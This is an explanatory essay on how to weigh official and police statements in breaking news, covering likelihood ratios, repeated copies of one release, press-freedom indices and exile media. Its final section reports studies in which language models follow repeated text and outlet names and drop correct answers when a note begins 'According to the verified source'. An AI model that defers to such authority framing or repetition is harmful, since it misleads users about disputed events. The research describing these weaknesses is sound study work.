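The editors' treatment of state media is easier to borrow. They keep a list of outlets whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly, and have largely ruled out some state outlets, such as Russia's RT, as sources of fact. They judge Xinhua by subject, generally accepting it for the Chinese government's official position and for many routine facts, but distrusting it where that government has a stake. This is more precise than giving the whole outlet one grade, because the same agency can be a good source for the date of a party congress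 and a bad one for the number of people who died in a protest.

### Do the rules favour officials?

Some sociologists argue that news routines give officials an advantage before anyone has weighed the evidence. *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and four co-authors, examined how British newspapers covered a supposed wave of muggings in the early 1970s. Reporters had to meet deadlines and show that they were impartial, so they relied on people whose positions made them seem authoritative, such as police chiefs, judges and ministers. Hall and his co-authors called these people "primary definers" because their first account sets the terms of the argument for everyone else. For example, once the police have said that a man pointed a gun, even sceptical reporters tend to focus on whether he did, and may never ask why officers stopped him.

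In 1990, the American political scientist Lance Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of opinion in their stories to the range of disagreement among leading officials. He tested this on the New York Times' coverage of US aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. While Congress fought over the aid, the paper carried plenty of opposition to it. When the opposition in Congress faded, so did the opposition in the paper, although polls still showed that most of the public was against the policy.

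If Bennett is right, reporters will challenge a police account more readily when another official does so first. That could partly explain why other officials contradicted so many of the failed accounts from 2025 and 2026. Accounts that only a neighbour disputed may have been just as wrong and received less attention.

Editors have good answers to some of this criticism. In the first hour the police may be the only people who know anything, and their statement is itself news because people will act on it. Reuters tells its journalists to talk to all sides of a dispute, which should bring in the family and the witnesses. Publishers in England and most US states also have some protection against libel claims when they accurately report an official statement, and usually less when they print a neighbour's accusation against a named officer.

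Another sociologist, Philip Schlesinger, objected in 1990 that Hall and his co-authors overstated how united officials are. Officials compete and leak against one another, and the people who define an event can change. Phones have since strengthened that objection. Many people may have seen the bystanders' videos of Alex Pretti's death before they read DHS's statement.

The criticism is most convincing when one side controls the scene and there is no video. The Chicago police union's spokesman became prominent because he was quick and easy to reach, which was no reason to think his accounts were true.

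### How much a statement should count

Probability theory offers a way to keep prominence and support apart. It starts with the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence arrives, called the prior odds. The next step is to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first of these divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence:

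posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The probabilities and ratios in the examples below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose the police say "he pointed a gun" with probability 0.95 if he did and 0.5 if he did not. The 0.5 includes cases where officers mistook a phone for a gun, or where a spokesman faithfully passed on what they told him, as well as cases where someone lied. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so someone who gave the claim even odds beforehand should move to odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66%.

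Now suppose the same spokesman says that the road is closed. The police would say this with probability 0.95 if it is closed and 0.02 if it is open, so the likelihood ratio is 47.5, and the same person should go from 50% to about 98% confidence that it is closed. The two results differ only because the probability that the police would make the claim if it were false was 0.5 in the first case and is 0.02 here. A stake weakens a claim because it makes the source more likely to make the claim even if it is false.

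| Chance that the police make the claim if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47.5 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the claim is a stock phrase that the police use whether or not it is true, so it should not change what a reader believes. In most cases, distrust can't reasonably go further than that. A reader should treat a police report of a gun as evidence that there was no gun only if they think the police are more likely to report a gun when there isn't one than when there is.

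City Bureau found that at least 43% of the Chicago union spokesman's accounts were false or misleading in crucial parts, but a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from that error rate alone. It would also require knowing how often he described a threat after shootings where there was one and after shootings where there was none. The error rate also depends on how common real threats are. With the invented figures for the gun claim, about 34% of the police statements would be false if half of the people shot had pointed a gun, but only 12% if four in five had. A police force can therefore have a fairly low error rate even though its statements add little evidence.

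### Five articles and one video

At hour 3 of the invented shooting, a bystander's video seems to show a phone. Suppose such a video is eight times as likely to appear if the man did not point a gun as if he did, so its likelihood ratio for the gun is 1/8. Multiplying even starting odds by 1.9 for the police statement and 1/8 for the video gives odds of about 0.24 to 1, or a 19% chance that he pointed a gun.

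An assistant that counts the five newspaper articles as five independent sources would multiply the odds by 1.9 five times, a factor of about 24.8. Dividing by 8 for the video leaves odds of 3.1 to 1, or a probability of 76%.

| | Police statement counted once | Five articles counted as five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 66% | 96% |
| After the video | 19% | 76% |

The two columns show opposite conclusions drawn from the same evidence. The left-hand conclusion is correct because newspapers that simply pass on a police statement will do so whether or not it is true. Each article is equally probable in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. Counting these articles as further evidence is a more serious mistake for language models because they tend to favour claims that appear more often in the text they are given.

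A newspaper that does its own checking adds some evidence. Suppose it would print the claim without qualification 90% of the time if the claim is true, but only 60% of the time if it is false, because its reporter sometimes finds a witness who contradicts the police. Its article then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence, but more than any number of copies of the police statement would add.

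Independence also comes in degrees. Two officers who compared notes before giving their statements are closer to one source than to two. Two neighbours who watched from the same window could easily make the same mistake, even without copying each other, because they shared the same bad view. A hospital or a coroner can be fairly independent of the police, although all of them are public authorities. The weight given to each new report should depend on how much more likely that report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given what earlier sources have said.

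To learn whether reports are independent, someone has to trace each claim to its origin, as OHCHR also asks its investigators to do. Counting the outlets in a list of links is not enough. Identical phrases and no detail beyond the police release suggest that an article is a copy. Tracing gets much harder when a newspaper drops the attribution halfway through an article, which is a good argument for AP's rule that reporters repeat it.

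Even corroboration by independent sources may not make an improbable report likely to be true. Samet raised the case of a few sources that confirm one another on something highly improbable. Under the Admiralty code, such a report could earn a 1, the best rating. But if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and three independent sources report the event, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, their combined ratio is 125. That raises the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%, so the event still probably did not happen.

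### When a source admits something that hurts it

Suppose that on day 3 of the invented shooting, the police revise their account and say that the man was holding a phone and never pointed a gun. If that is true, they might admit it this early with probability 0.4. If he did point a gun, they would almost never say this, so we can set that probability at 0.005. The admission is therefore 80 times as likely if the revised account is true. Starting from even odds, the admission alone makes the revised account about 99% likely, whereas the same force's first statement could raise the probability that he pointed a gun to only 66%.

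An admission that damages the source is strong evidence because sources rarely make one falsely. Sources with a stake often fail to admit things that are true, but this does little to weaken the admissions they do make. US federal courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but a judge may allow an unavailable witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

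The harder part is working out whose interest an admission hurts. Steven McCraw's admission that officers in Uvalde had waited embarrassed every force at the scene, including McCraw's own, the state police, so it deserved a lot of weight. McCraw's claim that the school district's police chief was to blame deserved much less, because it moved responsibility away from the state police.

An admission can also add little new evidence. If the bystander's video forced the police to change their account, the new account mostly repeats what the video already showed, and giving both full weight would be the same mistake as with the five newspapers. But if the police changed their account after interviewing the officers, or after watching footage nobody else has seen, the revision is new evidence. An assistant should therefore look for the reason the police gave for the change.

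People outside the authorities make admissions too. If the dead man's brother says the man owned a pistol, or a campaigner against the police says the man ignored an order to stop, that is stronger evidence than anything either of them says in his defence. An omission can be similar evidence, as when DHS's preliminary assessment of the Pretti shooting did not mention an attack on officers.

### Limits of the method

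The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the true ratios, and the starting odds matter just as much. If the chance of a gun before any evidence was 80% instead of 50%, the probability at hour 3 rises from 19% to 49%. If it was 20%, the probability falls to 6%.

Past cases are of limited help in choosing a prior. In more than half of the fatal police shootings in the Washington Post's database, the person killed had a gun. That might justify a prior above even odds, but having a gun is different from pointing it, as Pretti's death showed. The database also relies partly on police accounts, so a prior taken from it already depends partly on the trust in official accounts that the calculation is meant to test.

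Someone who trusts or distrusts the police could easily choose figures that lead back to their original view, and the decimals would make that view look like a finding. An assistant that told a user "19%" would be claiming knowledge it does not have. The method is better at exposing mistakes, such as counting the same statement repeatedly, than at producing a probability anyone should quote. Counting the police statement five times instead of once multiplies the odds by 1.9 to the fourth power, or about 13, regardless of the prior or the quality of the video.

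The method can allow for misleading videos. Suppose a genuine video would seem to show a phone with probability 0.8 if the man did not point a gun and 0.1 if he did, which would give a ratio of 8. Now add a one-in-five chance that the video is a fake made to show a phone whatever happened. The two probabilities become 0.84 and 0.28, the ratio drops to 3, and the chance that he pointed a gun rises from 19% to 39%. Modest doubt about authenticity, which is common in the first hours, therefore makes a video much weaker evidence.

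A genuine video can also be evidence about a different question from the one in dispute, like the missile video that Israeli officials cited after the Al-Ahli explosion. Video of a phone in someone's hand does not rule out a gun in the other hand or at the waist. Pretti had a phone and a gun, so the questions of whether he was armed and whether he threatened the officers have different answers.

The same discount has to apply to witnesses and activists who have a stake. Suppose the brother of the man in the invented shooting says the man was unarmed, and would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, a ratio of only 1.5. Combined with the police's ratio of 1.9 in the other direction, this leaves the chance of a gun at about 56%, close to where it was before either spoke, because each source said roughly what one would expect given its stake. A stranger who filmed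 from a bus stop, or a doctor who treated the man, could easily matter more than both.

Some stakes make a source more careful. An agency that knows its body-camera footage will come out within days has a reason to avoid claims the footage will contradict, and a human rights group that depends on its reputation has a similar reason to check its claims before publishing. This is a reason to give a police statement more weight when the officers wore cameras and the law requires prompt release. But fear of exposure evidently does not restrain everyone, since officials in Minneapolis made claims that bystanders' videos contradicted within hours.

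Discounting police statements is unfair to officers who tell the truth. If a man did point a gun and the police say so, readers will discount their word because other officers have falsely said the same thing. The Justice Department's findings in Ferguson suggest that this happens. But treating the claim as reliable would be unfair to the person the police shot, who often cannot answer.

Police can reduce the problem by giving details that others can check. OHCHR notes that precise claims are easier to prove or disprove than vague ones, so a spokesman who says where officers found the weapon and when the footage will be public runs a greater risk of being proved wrong than one who mentions an "armed confrontation". The details must also bear on the disputed point. The image of a gun in the first reports on Adam Toledo's death did not show whether he was holding it when the officer fired.

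## How should press freedom change the weight of an official statement?

A spokesman who gives checkable details takes a risk only if someone is free to check them and publish the result. An official claim that nobody has contradicted after a day is more credible if reporters had that freedom. Where contradicting officials can lead to prison, or nobody independent can reach the scene, false claims tend to go uncontradicted too, so the lack of contradiction is weak evidence.

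### What a day of silence is worth

Suppose that in each of two countries, 30% of official statements about some kind of event are false. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In the open country, somebody publicly contradicts 70% of false statements and 10% of true ones within a day. Out of 1,000 statements, 300 are false and 700 are true. After a day, nobody has contradicted 90 of the false statements and 630 of the true ones, so an uncontradicted statement has a 90 in 720 chance of being false, or 12.5%.

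In the closed country, people contradict 5% of false statements and 2% of true ones. After a day, 285 false and 686 true statements remain uncontradicted, so an uncontradicted statement still has about a 29% chance of being false.

| Chance that the statement is false | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% |
| After a day without contradiction | 12.5% | 29% |
| After a contradiction | 75% | 52% |

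Even in the closed country, the statement is more likely to be true than false, so a lack of press freedom is no reason to believe the opposite of what the government announces. A government that rarely faces exposure may well lie more often, but the starting estimate of how often its statements are false should already include that. If half of the closed country's statements were false, a day without contradicting reports would lower the probability that this one is false only from 50% to 49%.

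The bottom row depends heavily on who contradicts the official statement. If only people willing to risk prison speak up, they may contradict true statements much less often, say 0.5% of the time, and a contradiction from them would raise the doubt to 81% instead of 52%. Opponents abroad who lose nothing by being wrong could easily be less careful.

Contradictions also take time to appear. Within the first hour, people in the open country might contradict only 10% of false statements and 2% of true ones, so a statement nobody has contradicted would still have a 28% chance of being false. At hour 1 of the invented shooting, the absence of a contradiction would therefore be almost no evidence that the statement is true, even in a country with an excellent press.

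An assistant also has to find any contradiction that has been published. If its search returns only half of them, finding none after a day in the open country leaves the doubt at 23% instead of 12.5%. The search is especially likely to miss contradictions when local reporters write in a language it did not cover.

### How governments prevent contradiction

On 4 March 2022, eight days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, with prison terms of up to 15 years. Courts have treated the defence ministry's statements as proof of what is true. A month later, reporters found dead civilians in the streets of Bucha, near Kyiv, and the ministry called the images staged. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin went through the evidence on YouTube, and a Moscow court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison.

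A reporter in Moscow who doubted the ministry therefore had a good reason to keep quiet. But Russia no longer controlled Bucha, and Ukraine let in foreign reporters, whom Russian law could not stop from checking the ministry's claim. The day after the ministry's denial, the New York Times published satellite images showing that bodies were already in the street while Russian troops still held the town.

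In Gaza, the main obstacle is physical. Since October 2023, Israel has not let foreign journalists enter on their own, though its army escorts some in. *Three years on, Israel still bars foreign journalists from entering Gaza* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reports that this was still true more than a year into a declared ceasefire. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says*, the government told the High Court on 18 October 2026 that security risks still ruled out unescorted entry. The Foreign Press Association, which brought the case, argues that aid workers can already enter and move around, and that reporters on army tours cannot choose where to go or whom to interview.

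The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group in New York, points out that foreign journalists reported independently from Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukrainian-held war zones. CPJ compares Israel's ban on independent foreign reporting from Gaza to the policies of Myanmar and Russia, and to the restrictions in West Papua. A model doesn't have to decide whether the ban is justified in order to weigh a statement about Gaza, because foreign journalists can't independently check the statement in either case.

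Palestinian journalists report from Gaza and often contradict the Israeli army. But they can rarely see the intelligence behind a strike, and Hamas has threatened and arrested reporters who angered it. Israel's ban on foreign journalists entering Gaza independently makes it harder for outsiders to check the army's claims, Hamas's claims and the local journalists' reports.

Iran cut most of its population off from the internet on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with the United States and Israel. The blackout lasted 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). Most people who lived near a bombed building could not post a video of it or dispute an official account of what had happened there, whether that account came from Iran, the United States or Israel.

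The Iranian government may lose its power to cut off the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a deputy communications minister on Starlink, the satellite internet service. He said that if Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Silence from Iran would then be better evidence, even if Iranian law did not change.

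### What the indices count

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has ranked countries by press freedom since 2002. The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index* explains the method RSF introduced in 2022. RSF scores 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100, where 100 is the freest. It combines a tally of abuses against journalists and news outlets with a questionnaire for journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. The final score is the average of five scores covering politics, law, the economy, society and culture, and safety.

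The average score in RSF's 2026 press freedom index was the lowest in the index's history. RSF (2026) placed 52.2% of countries in its two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious", up from 13.7% in 2002. Legal scores fell the most, and got worse in 110 of the 180 countries. Norway ranked first and Eritrea last. The United States dropped seven places to 64th. Israel ranked 116th, Palestine 156th, Russia 172nd, Iran 177th and China 178th.

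CPJ counts journalists who have been killed or imprisoned, or have gone missing, because of their work, rather than scoring countries. Its *Data Methodology and FAQs* requires at least two credible sources for each case. *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* lists 330 journalists in prison on 1 December 2025, including 50 in China, 30 in Myanmar, 29 in Israel and 27 in Russia. Governments held 61% of them on "anti-state" charges such as terrorism. The census covers a single night, so it omits Mario Guevara, a journalist whom the United States detained for months in 2025 and deported before December.

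The ban on entering Gaza has made CPJ's own data less reliable. In June 2026, CPJ began a review because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had published obituaries describing people on its list of killed journalists as fighters (CPJ, 2026). No outside researcher had been able to check the cases in person. CPJ had also chosen to treat the death of any verified journalist in Gaza as work-related unless there was definitive proof otherwise (CPJ, 2023).

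The review removed 22 names, 19 of them for taking part in combat, and reinstated six, according to CPJ's *Journalist casualties in the Israel-Gaza war* (2023, still being updated). The removals equal about a tenth of the 209 people CPJ had listed in June as killed by Israel in Gaza or in Israeli detention. New Lines Magazine's *Inside the Dispute Over How To Define a Journalist* reports that Israel's foreign ministry used the review to equate Gaza's journalists with terrorists, while critics on the other side accused CPJ of helping to discredit Palestinian reporters. CPJ published the names it had got wrong, which is a good reason to trust its remaining entries more, but it took almost three years to find some of these errors.

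Counts of jailed and killed journalists are a poor guide to how much it means when no one contradicts an official statement. They record punishment, and a country where nobody dares to contradict the government may have very few journalists to punish. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) also warns that it probably misses cases in closed societies and during internet blackouts.

### Should a model use the score?

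A developer could put RSF's scores into a model's instructions and tell it to give less weight to uncontradicted official claims from low-scoring countries. The scores reflect some of the factors that determine whether a false claim would be exposed, since harsh laws and violence deter people from contradicting officials. They are available before the event, so the model doesn't have to assess a country's press in the few seconds before it answers. They also apply one standard to every country, which could stop the model from doubting mainly the governments its training data criticises most.

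But nobody seems to have measured how often people contradict false official statements at different levels of the index, so any conversion from scores to probabilities would be guesswork. The index also averages five scores, which can hide the legal risk of contradicting the government. Imagine one country that scores 90 for law, 80 for safety, 70 for politics, 40 for society and 20 for the economy, and another that scores 30, 50, 40, 90 and 90. Both average 60. Newspapers are poor in the first country and rich in the second, but only journalists in the second could go to prison for accusing the government of lying.

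Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023) examines the odd result that Afghanistan ranked above India in that year's index. India's government, which has a stake in the ranking, dismissed the index as "non-transparent". Whether or not that complaint is fair, it is hard to believe that a false official statement was more likely to be publicly contradicted in Kabul, under the Taliban, than in Delhi.

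A single score also hides differences within a country. If an Israeli minister misstated the budget, Hebrew newspapers would probably report the error within hours, but they cannot send a reporter to a bombed street in Gaza. CPJ notes that Israeli citizens and Palestinians in the occupied territory live under radically different standards of justice. It is also unclear whether a model should use Israel's score or Palestine's for an Israeli statement about Gaza.

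Governments of free countries mislead people too, and a free press cannot always catch them. In August 1964 the US government announced a second North Vietnamese attack on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. North Vietnam denied it, but American reporters had no access to the ships or the intercepted messages, and Congress authorised military force three days later. A historian at the National Security Agency concluded that the attack had never happened, in a study the agency released in 2005.

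Some critics see the RSF ranking as Western, but this is a weak objection to using it to weigh official statements. *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), an opinion piece in the French geopolitics magazine Conflits, objects that RSF treats the press as an adversary of the state everywhere, although in some countries the media also serve stability and national cohesion. This objection may be fair when the index is used to rank countries morally. But journalists who put cohesion first will presumably contradict officials less often, and the model needs to allow for that.

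Two of the magazine's examples are more useful. Qatar ranks 75th, not far below the United States, although RSF acknowledges that Qatari media often follow the government's line and that domestic politics is sensitive. A model that relied on this rank would treat a lack of reporting on Qatari politics as stronger evidence than it is. Conflits also finds it strange that the United Arab Emirates ranks behind Niger and Mali, which hold journalists in prison, when the Emirates appear to hold none. But a country can also have no journalists in prison because they are too afraid to publish anything that might put them there, so RSF's low rank may well be right.

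The scores are probably least certain for the countries where a model would need them most. DW Akademie reported that, under the method RSF used before 2022, between one and five people completed the questionnaire in some African countries, and that RSF itself called the survey qualitative and not representative. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, RSF's Clayton Weimers said that correspondents who cannot work in a country monitor it from abroad.

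The index also lags behind events, because each edition mostly covers the previous calendar year. RSF (2022) made an exception for Russia, Ukraine and Mali, where conditions had changed dramatically in early 2022. Otherwise, the ranking published that May would not have reflected Russia's "false information" law.

### Exile media

If a model discounts official statements from closed countries, it will often rely instead on exile media, outlets run by journalists who have left. These journalists may be the only people who can publish a challenge to the official account in the country's own language. Leaving protects them better than it protects their sources at home. RSF reports that Russia prosecutes journalists even after they have gone abroad, but CPJ reports that governments have jailed reporters still in the country on accusations that include cooperating with exiled media.

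Exile outlets have their own interests. Many of their journalists left because the government persecuted them, their readers tend to distrust the government already, and some of their money comes from the government's rivals. Radio Farda, which broadcasts to Iran from abroad, is part of a network funded by the US Congress. US law protects its editorial independence, so it doesn't count as state media, but in 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reports that the American group Freedom House lowered Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100. Freedom House has also long depended on US government grants. The lower score is still easy to believe, because the 88-day blackout would justify it.

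Exile reporters are most convincing when they publish evidence that others can check. Russia's defence ministry last gave a total for its war dead, 5,937, in September 2022. Since then Mediazona, a Russian outlet whose editors work largely from abroad, and the BBC's Russian service have compiled a list of names from obituaries, local news, graves and official records. By 2025 it had passed 100,000. A reader who distrusts both outlets can look up a name and find the obituary. By contrast, readers cannot check an exile channel's report of a quarrel inside the government when its only source is one anonymous official.

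These outlets can also lose their funding. RSF says US staff cuts led American-funded broadcasters to close, suspend or shrink services in countries where they were among the last reliable sources. After such cuts, an assistant may find fewer reports that contradict a government, even if the government is no more honest than before.

### Asking who could have checked

A model could weigh each claim by who was in a position to check it, whether they could publish what they found, and whether they have had time, instead of using the country's press-freedom score. The two methods often give different answers.

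| Official claim | Who could check it? | Could they publish? | Weight of a day's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials say that a driver in Minneapolis rammed officers | Bystanders, reporters, city officials | Yes | High |
| Russia says that the bodies in Bucha were staged | Foreign reporters in the town, satellite companies | Yes, outside Russia | High |
| The Israeli army says that a strike in Gaza hit a command post | Palestinian reporters, for the visible damage | Yes, at great risk | Low |
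| A foreign air force says that it killed no civilians in Iran, during the blackout | Residents, hospitals | Hardly | Low |
| The US government says that its ships came under attack at sea | Their crews, the attackers | The crews could not; readers distrusted the attackers | Low |

The United States appears in both the first and last rows, with very different chances of exposure under the same constitution. The fourth row applies to any air force, whatever its home country's press freedom rank, because everyone who could contradict it is in Iran.

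Under this rule, the model has to work out who was at the scene from the same few pages that left the question open, and it could easily imagine witnesses or overlook real ones. It could also apply the rule more strictly to governments it has learned to distrust. Outsiders would find it much harder to audit hundreds of separate judgements about who might have seen what than to verify that a model used a published score correctly. A developer could reduce that problem by requiring the model to name the people it thinks could have checked the statement.

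The case-by-case rule is still the better default, because a press-freedom score only approximates whether reporters could contradict an official statement about a particular event. The score is useful when the model knows nothing else. For example, after an explosion in a small Eritrean town, Eritrea's place at the bottom of the ranking is a sensible reason to give almost no weight to the absence of contradicting reports.

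Better information about the case should then override the country's press freedom rank. When a Ukrainian airliner crashed near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board, Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and denied that a missile had hit it. Canada's prime minister contradicted them the next day, and on 11 January Iran admitted that its own forces had shot the plane down. Iran's rank suggests that such a claim could stand for months, but Canada and Ukraine had lost citizens, the United States was watching Iranian missiles by satellite, and someone on the ground had filmed the strike.

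## Which sources do language models favour when accounts conflict?

In experiments, language models have tended to favour governments and well-known outlets when sources disagree, and to favour repeated claims even more strongly. The experiments used trivia, invented facts and past political news rather than unfolding events, so applying the results to breaking news takes some guesswork.

### A test with invented facts

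In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that described the same person or thing and differed in only one fact. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The people, buildings, organisations and events in the 7,440 pairs were all invented, so no model could know the answer from its training.

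The researchers also invented the sources. A table might come from the civil registry of a fictional town, a newspaper with a typical American name, a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505, or a person with an ordinary name. Real sources would have mixed the effect of a source being a newspaper with whatever a model had learned about a particular newspaper, such as the New York Times.

Each model had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, first without sources and then with them, and measured the difference:

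source preference = P(A) with sources named − P(A) without sources

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the government on that question is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick the first or the second table regardless of content.

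All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both individual people and social media users. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.74. That is high for models from four developers. The most likely explanation is that they all learned from text in which people treat institutions as more credible.

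The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This could put a small local paper at a disadvantage against a national one that merely copied the police statement. Most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person in question, which would help the local paper a little.

Putting the government first is a sensible default for these questions. A civil registry is a better source for a date of birth than a stranger's post, and the invented agencies had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models trust a government less when it has a stake in the answer. Schuster and colleagues argue that there is no perfect, context-free ranking for developers to train models towards. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that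 marginalised people can sometimes be more credible than the official view.

The design has other limits. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first. All the questions were in English, and other languages could give different results. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that retrieving state media, especially outlets aimed at foreigners, widens the differences between a model's answers in different languages. The invented governments also had no history of honesty or censorship, so the ranking doesn't show how models treat official statements from countries with different levels of press freedom.

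### Repetition can outweigh the source

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, the least favoured source, and presented that claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference | Which claim the models then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two accounts | 34 points | Social media |
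| Two copies, both from one account | 30 points | Social media |
| One copy, with two accounts named above it | 6 points | Government |

The models responded mostly to how many times the text appeared. If they had been counting sources, the third arrangement would have worked about as well as the first, because two accounts support the claim in both. The second would have had no effect, because repeating one account adds no evidence. Repetition even made most models favour an unsourced claim over a sourced one.

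Newspapers usually reword a police statement rather than copy it verbatim. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested a similar kind of repetition using real web pages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models received up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and rewordings of a single document in the other.

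A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer on 64% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 76% when they were rewordings of the same text. The other three models also changed their answers more often after rewordings, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but rewordings became more persuasive as the number grew. Five newsrooms that rewrite the same police release produce material much like these rewordings.

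The effect was weaker when the models had already seen one document on each side. They changed their answers less often, and Llama-3.1-70B gave distinct documents relatively more weight, although rewordings still had more influence in some of the smaller models. An assistant that retrieves both the police statement and a report on the bystander's video may therefore be harder to sway with further copies of the statement. But at hour 1 of the invented shooting there is no video, and every page supports the police.

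Asking a model which page swayed its answer may not reveal the right one. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one to check. The model was right on only 26% of questions.

### Real outlets and newer models

When models choose between articles from real news outlets, the outlet's name can matter more than the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) asked 12 models to choose one of three articles about the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They repeated this for 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that rates outlets' political leanings. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices largely followed the names.

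Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article. About 55% of GPT-4o's citations went to the left-leaning articles. Removing the outlets' names shrank this lean, and swapping them reversed it almost entirely. GPT-4o correctly identified an article's political side 64% of the time from its text and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

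Neither study tested whether the favoured articles were more accurate, so the results do not prove that the models were wrong to favour these outlets. A model that had learned which outlets publish fewer errors might also favour articles based on the outlet's name.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour reliable outlets. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a real news outlet had given a different number and asked again. The 132 outlets ranged from very reliable to poor, according to a combination of existing ratings. Given two outlets, a sensible reader would revise further towards the number from the more reliable one, but the models did so only 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much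 influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

Newer and larger models were better at revising their answers towards the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The models had some knowledge of which outlets were reliable, since the ratings they gave when asked correlated moderately (0.41) with existing ratings, but they largely failed to use this knowledge when revising their answers.

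This seems to conflict with the strong ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, possibly because models distinguish a registry from a stranger more readily than a good newspaper from a bad one. The models in the numerical test could also fall back on their own first answer, but no model could know anything about Sarah Kim. Breaking news is more like the Sarah Kim case, because the training data contains nothing about the event.

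Some newer models will abandon a correct answer if a source sounds official enough. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (September 2026) took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no such effect. The models answered in their own words, so the result does not depend on a multiple-choice format.

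The test is somewhat unfair, because the prompt told the models that the source was verified. An ordinary news outlet had much less influence in the numerical test, where GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers after an outlet contradicted them. The two tests used different models and questions, but the word "verified" probably explains much of the difference. Kumar and Chopra tested five models with several wordings, and in all five a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source changed the most. If "police confirmed" has a similar effect, a reporter's choice of verb could change how much weight a model gives to a claim that nobody outside the police has checked.

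There is less evidence on real official bodies. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models with arguments for false or exaggerated claims. Attributing the clearly false claims to the World Health Organization (WHO) moved all four models one to two points towards them on the study's scale. For claims stated in absolute terms, the WHO's name pushed the models further away.

The source's nationality also matters. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when these were attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, and the model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. The experiment tested individuals rather than governments, but it gives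 a reason to doubt that models treat real governments the same way as invented ones. A direct test would attribute the same claim to, say, a Norwegian and an Eritrean ministry and compare how far a model's answer moved, but none of these studies did this.

### Declining to choose

When two unsourced tables disagree about an invented birth date, a model should say that it can't tell which is right. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Only two, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, ever gave it more than 50%.

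Naming the sources made little difference for most models. Among the exceptions, the larger of two Qwen models became less likely to abstain (59% to 46%), while the smaller became more likely to (46% to 56%). When the models did answer, they still preferred institutions, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources as they had before.

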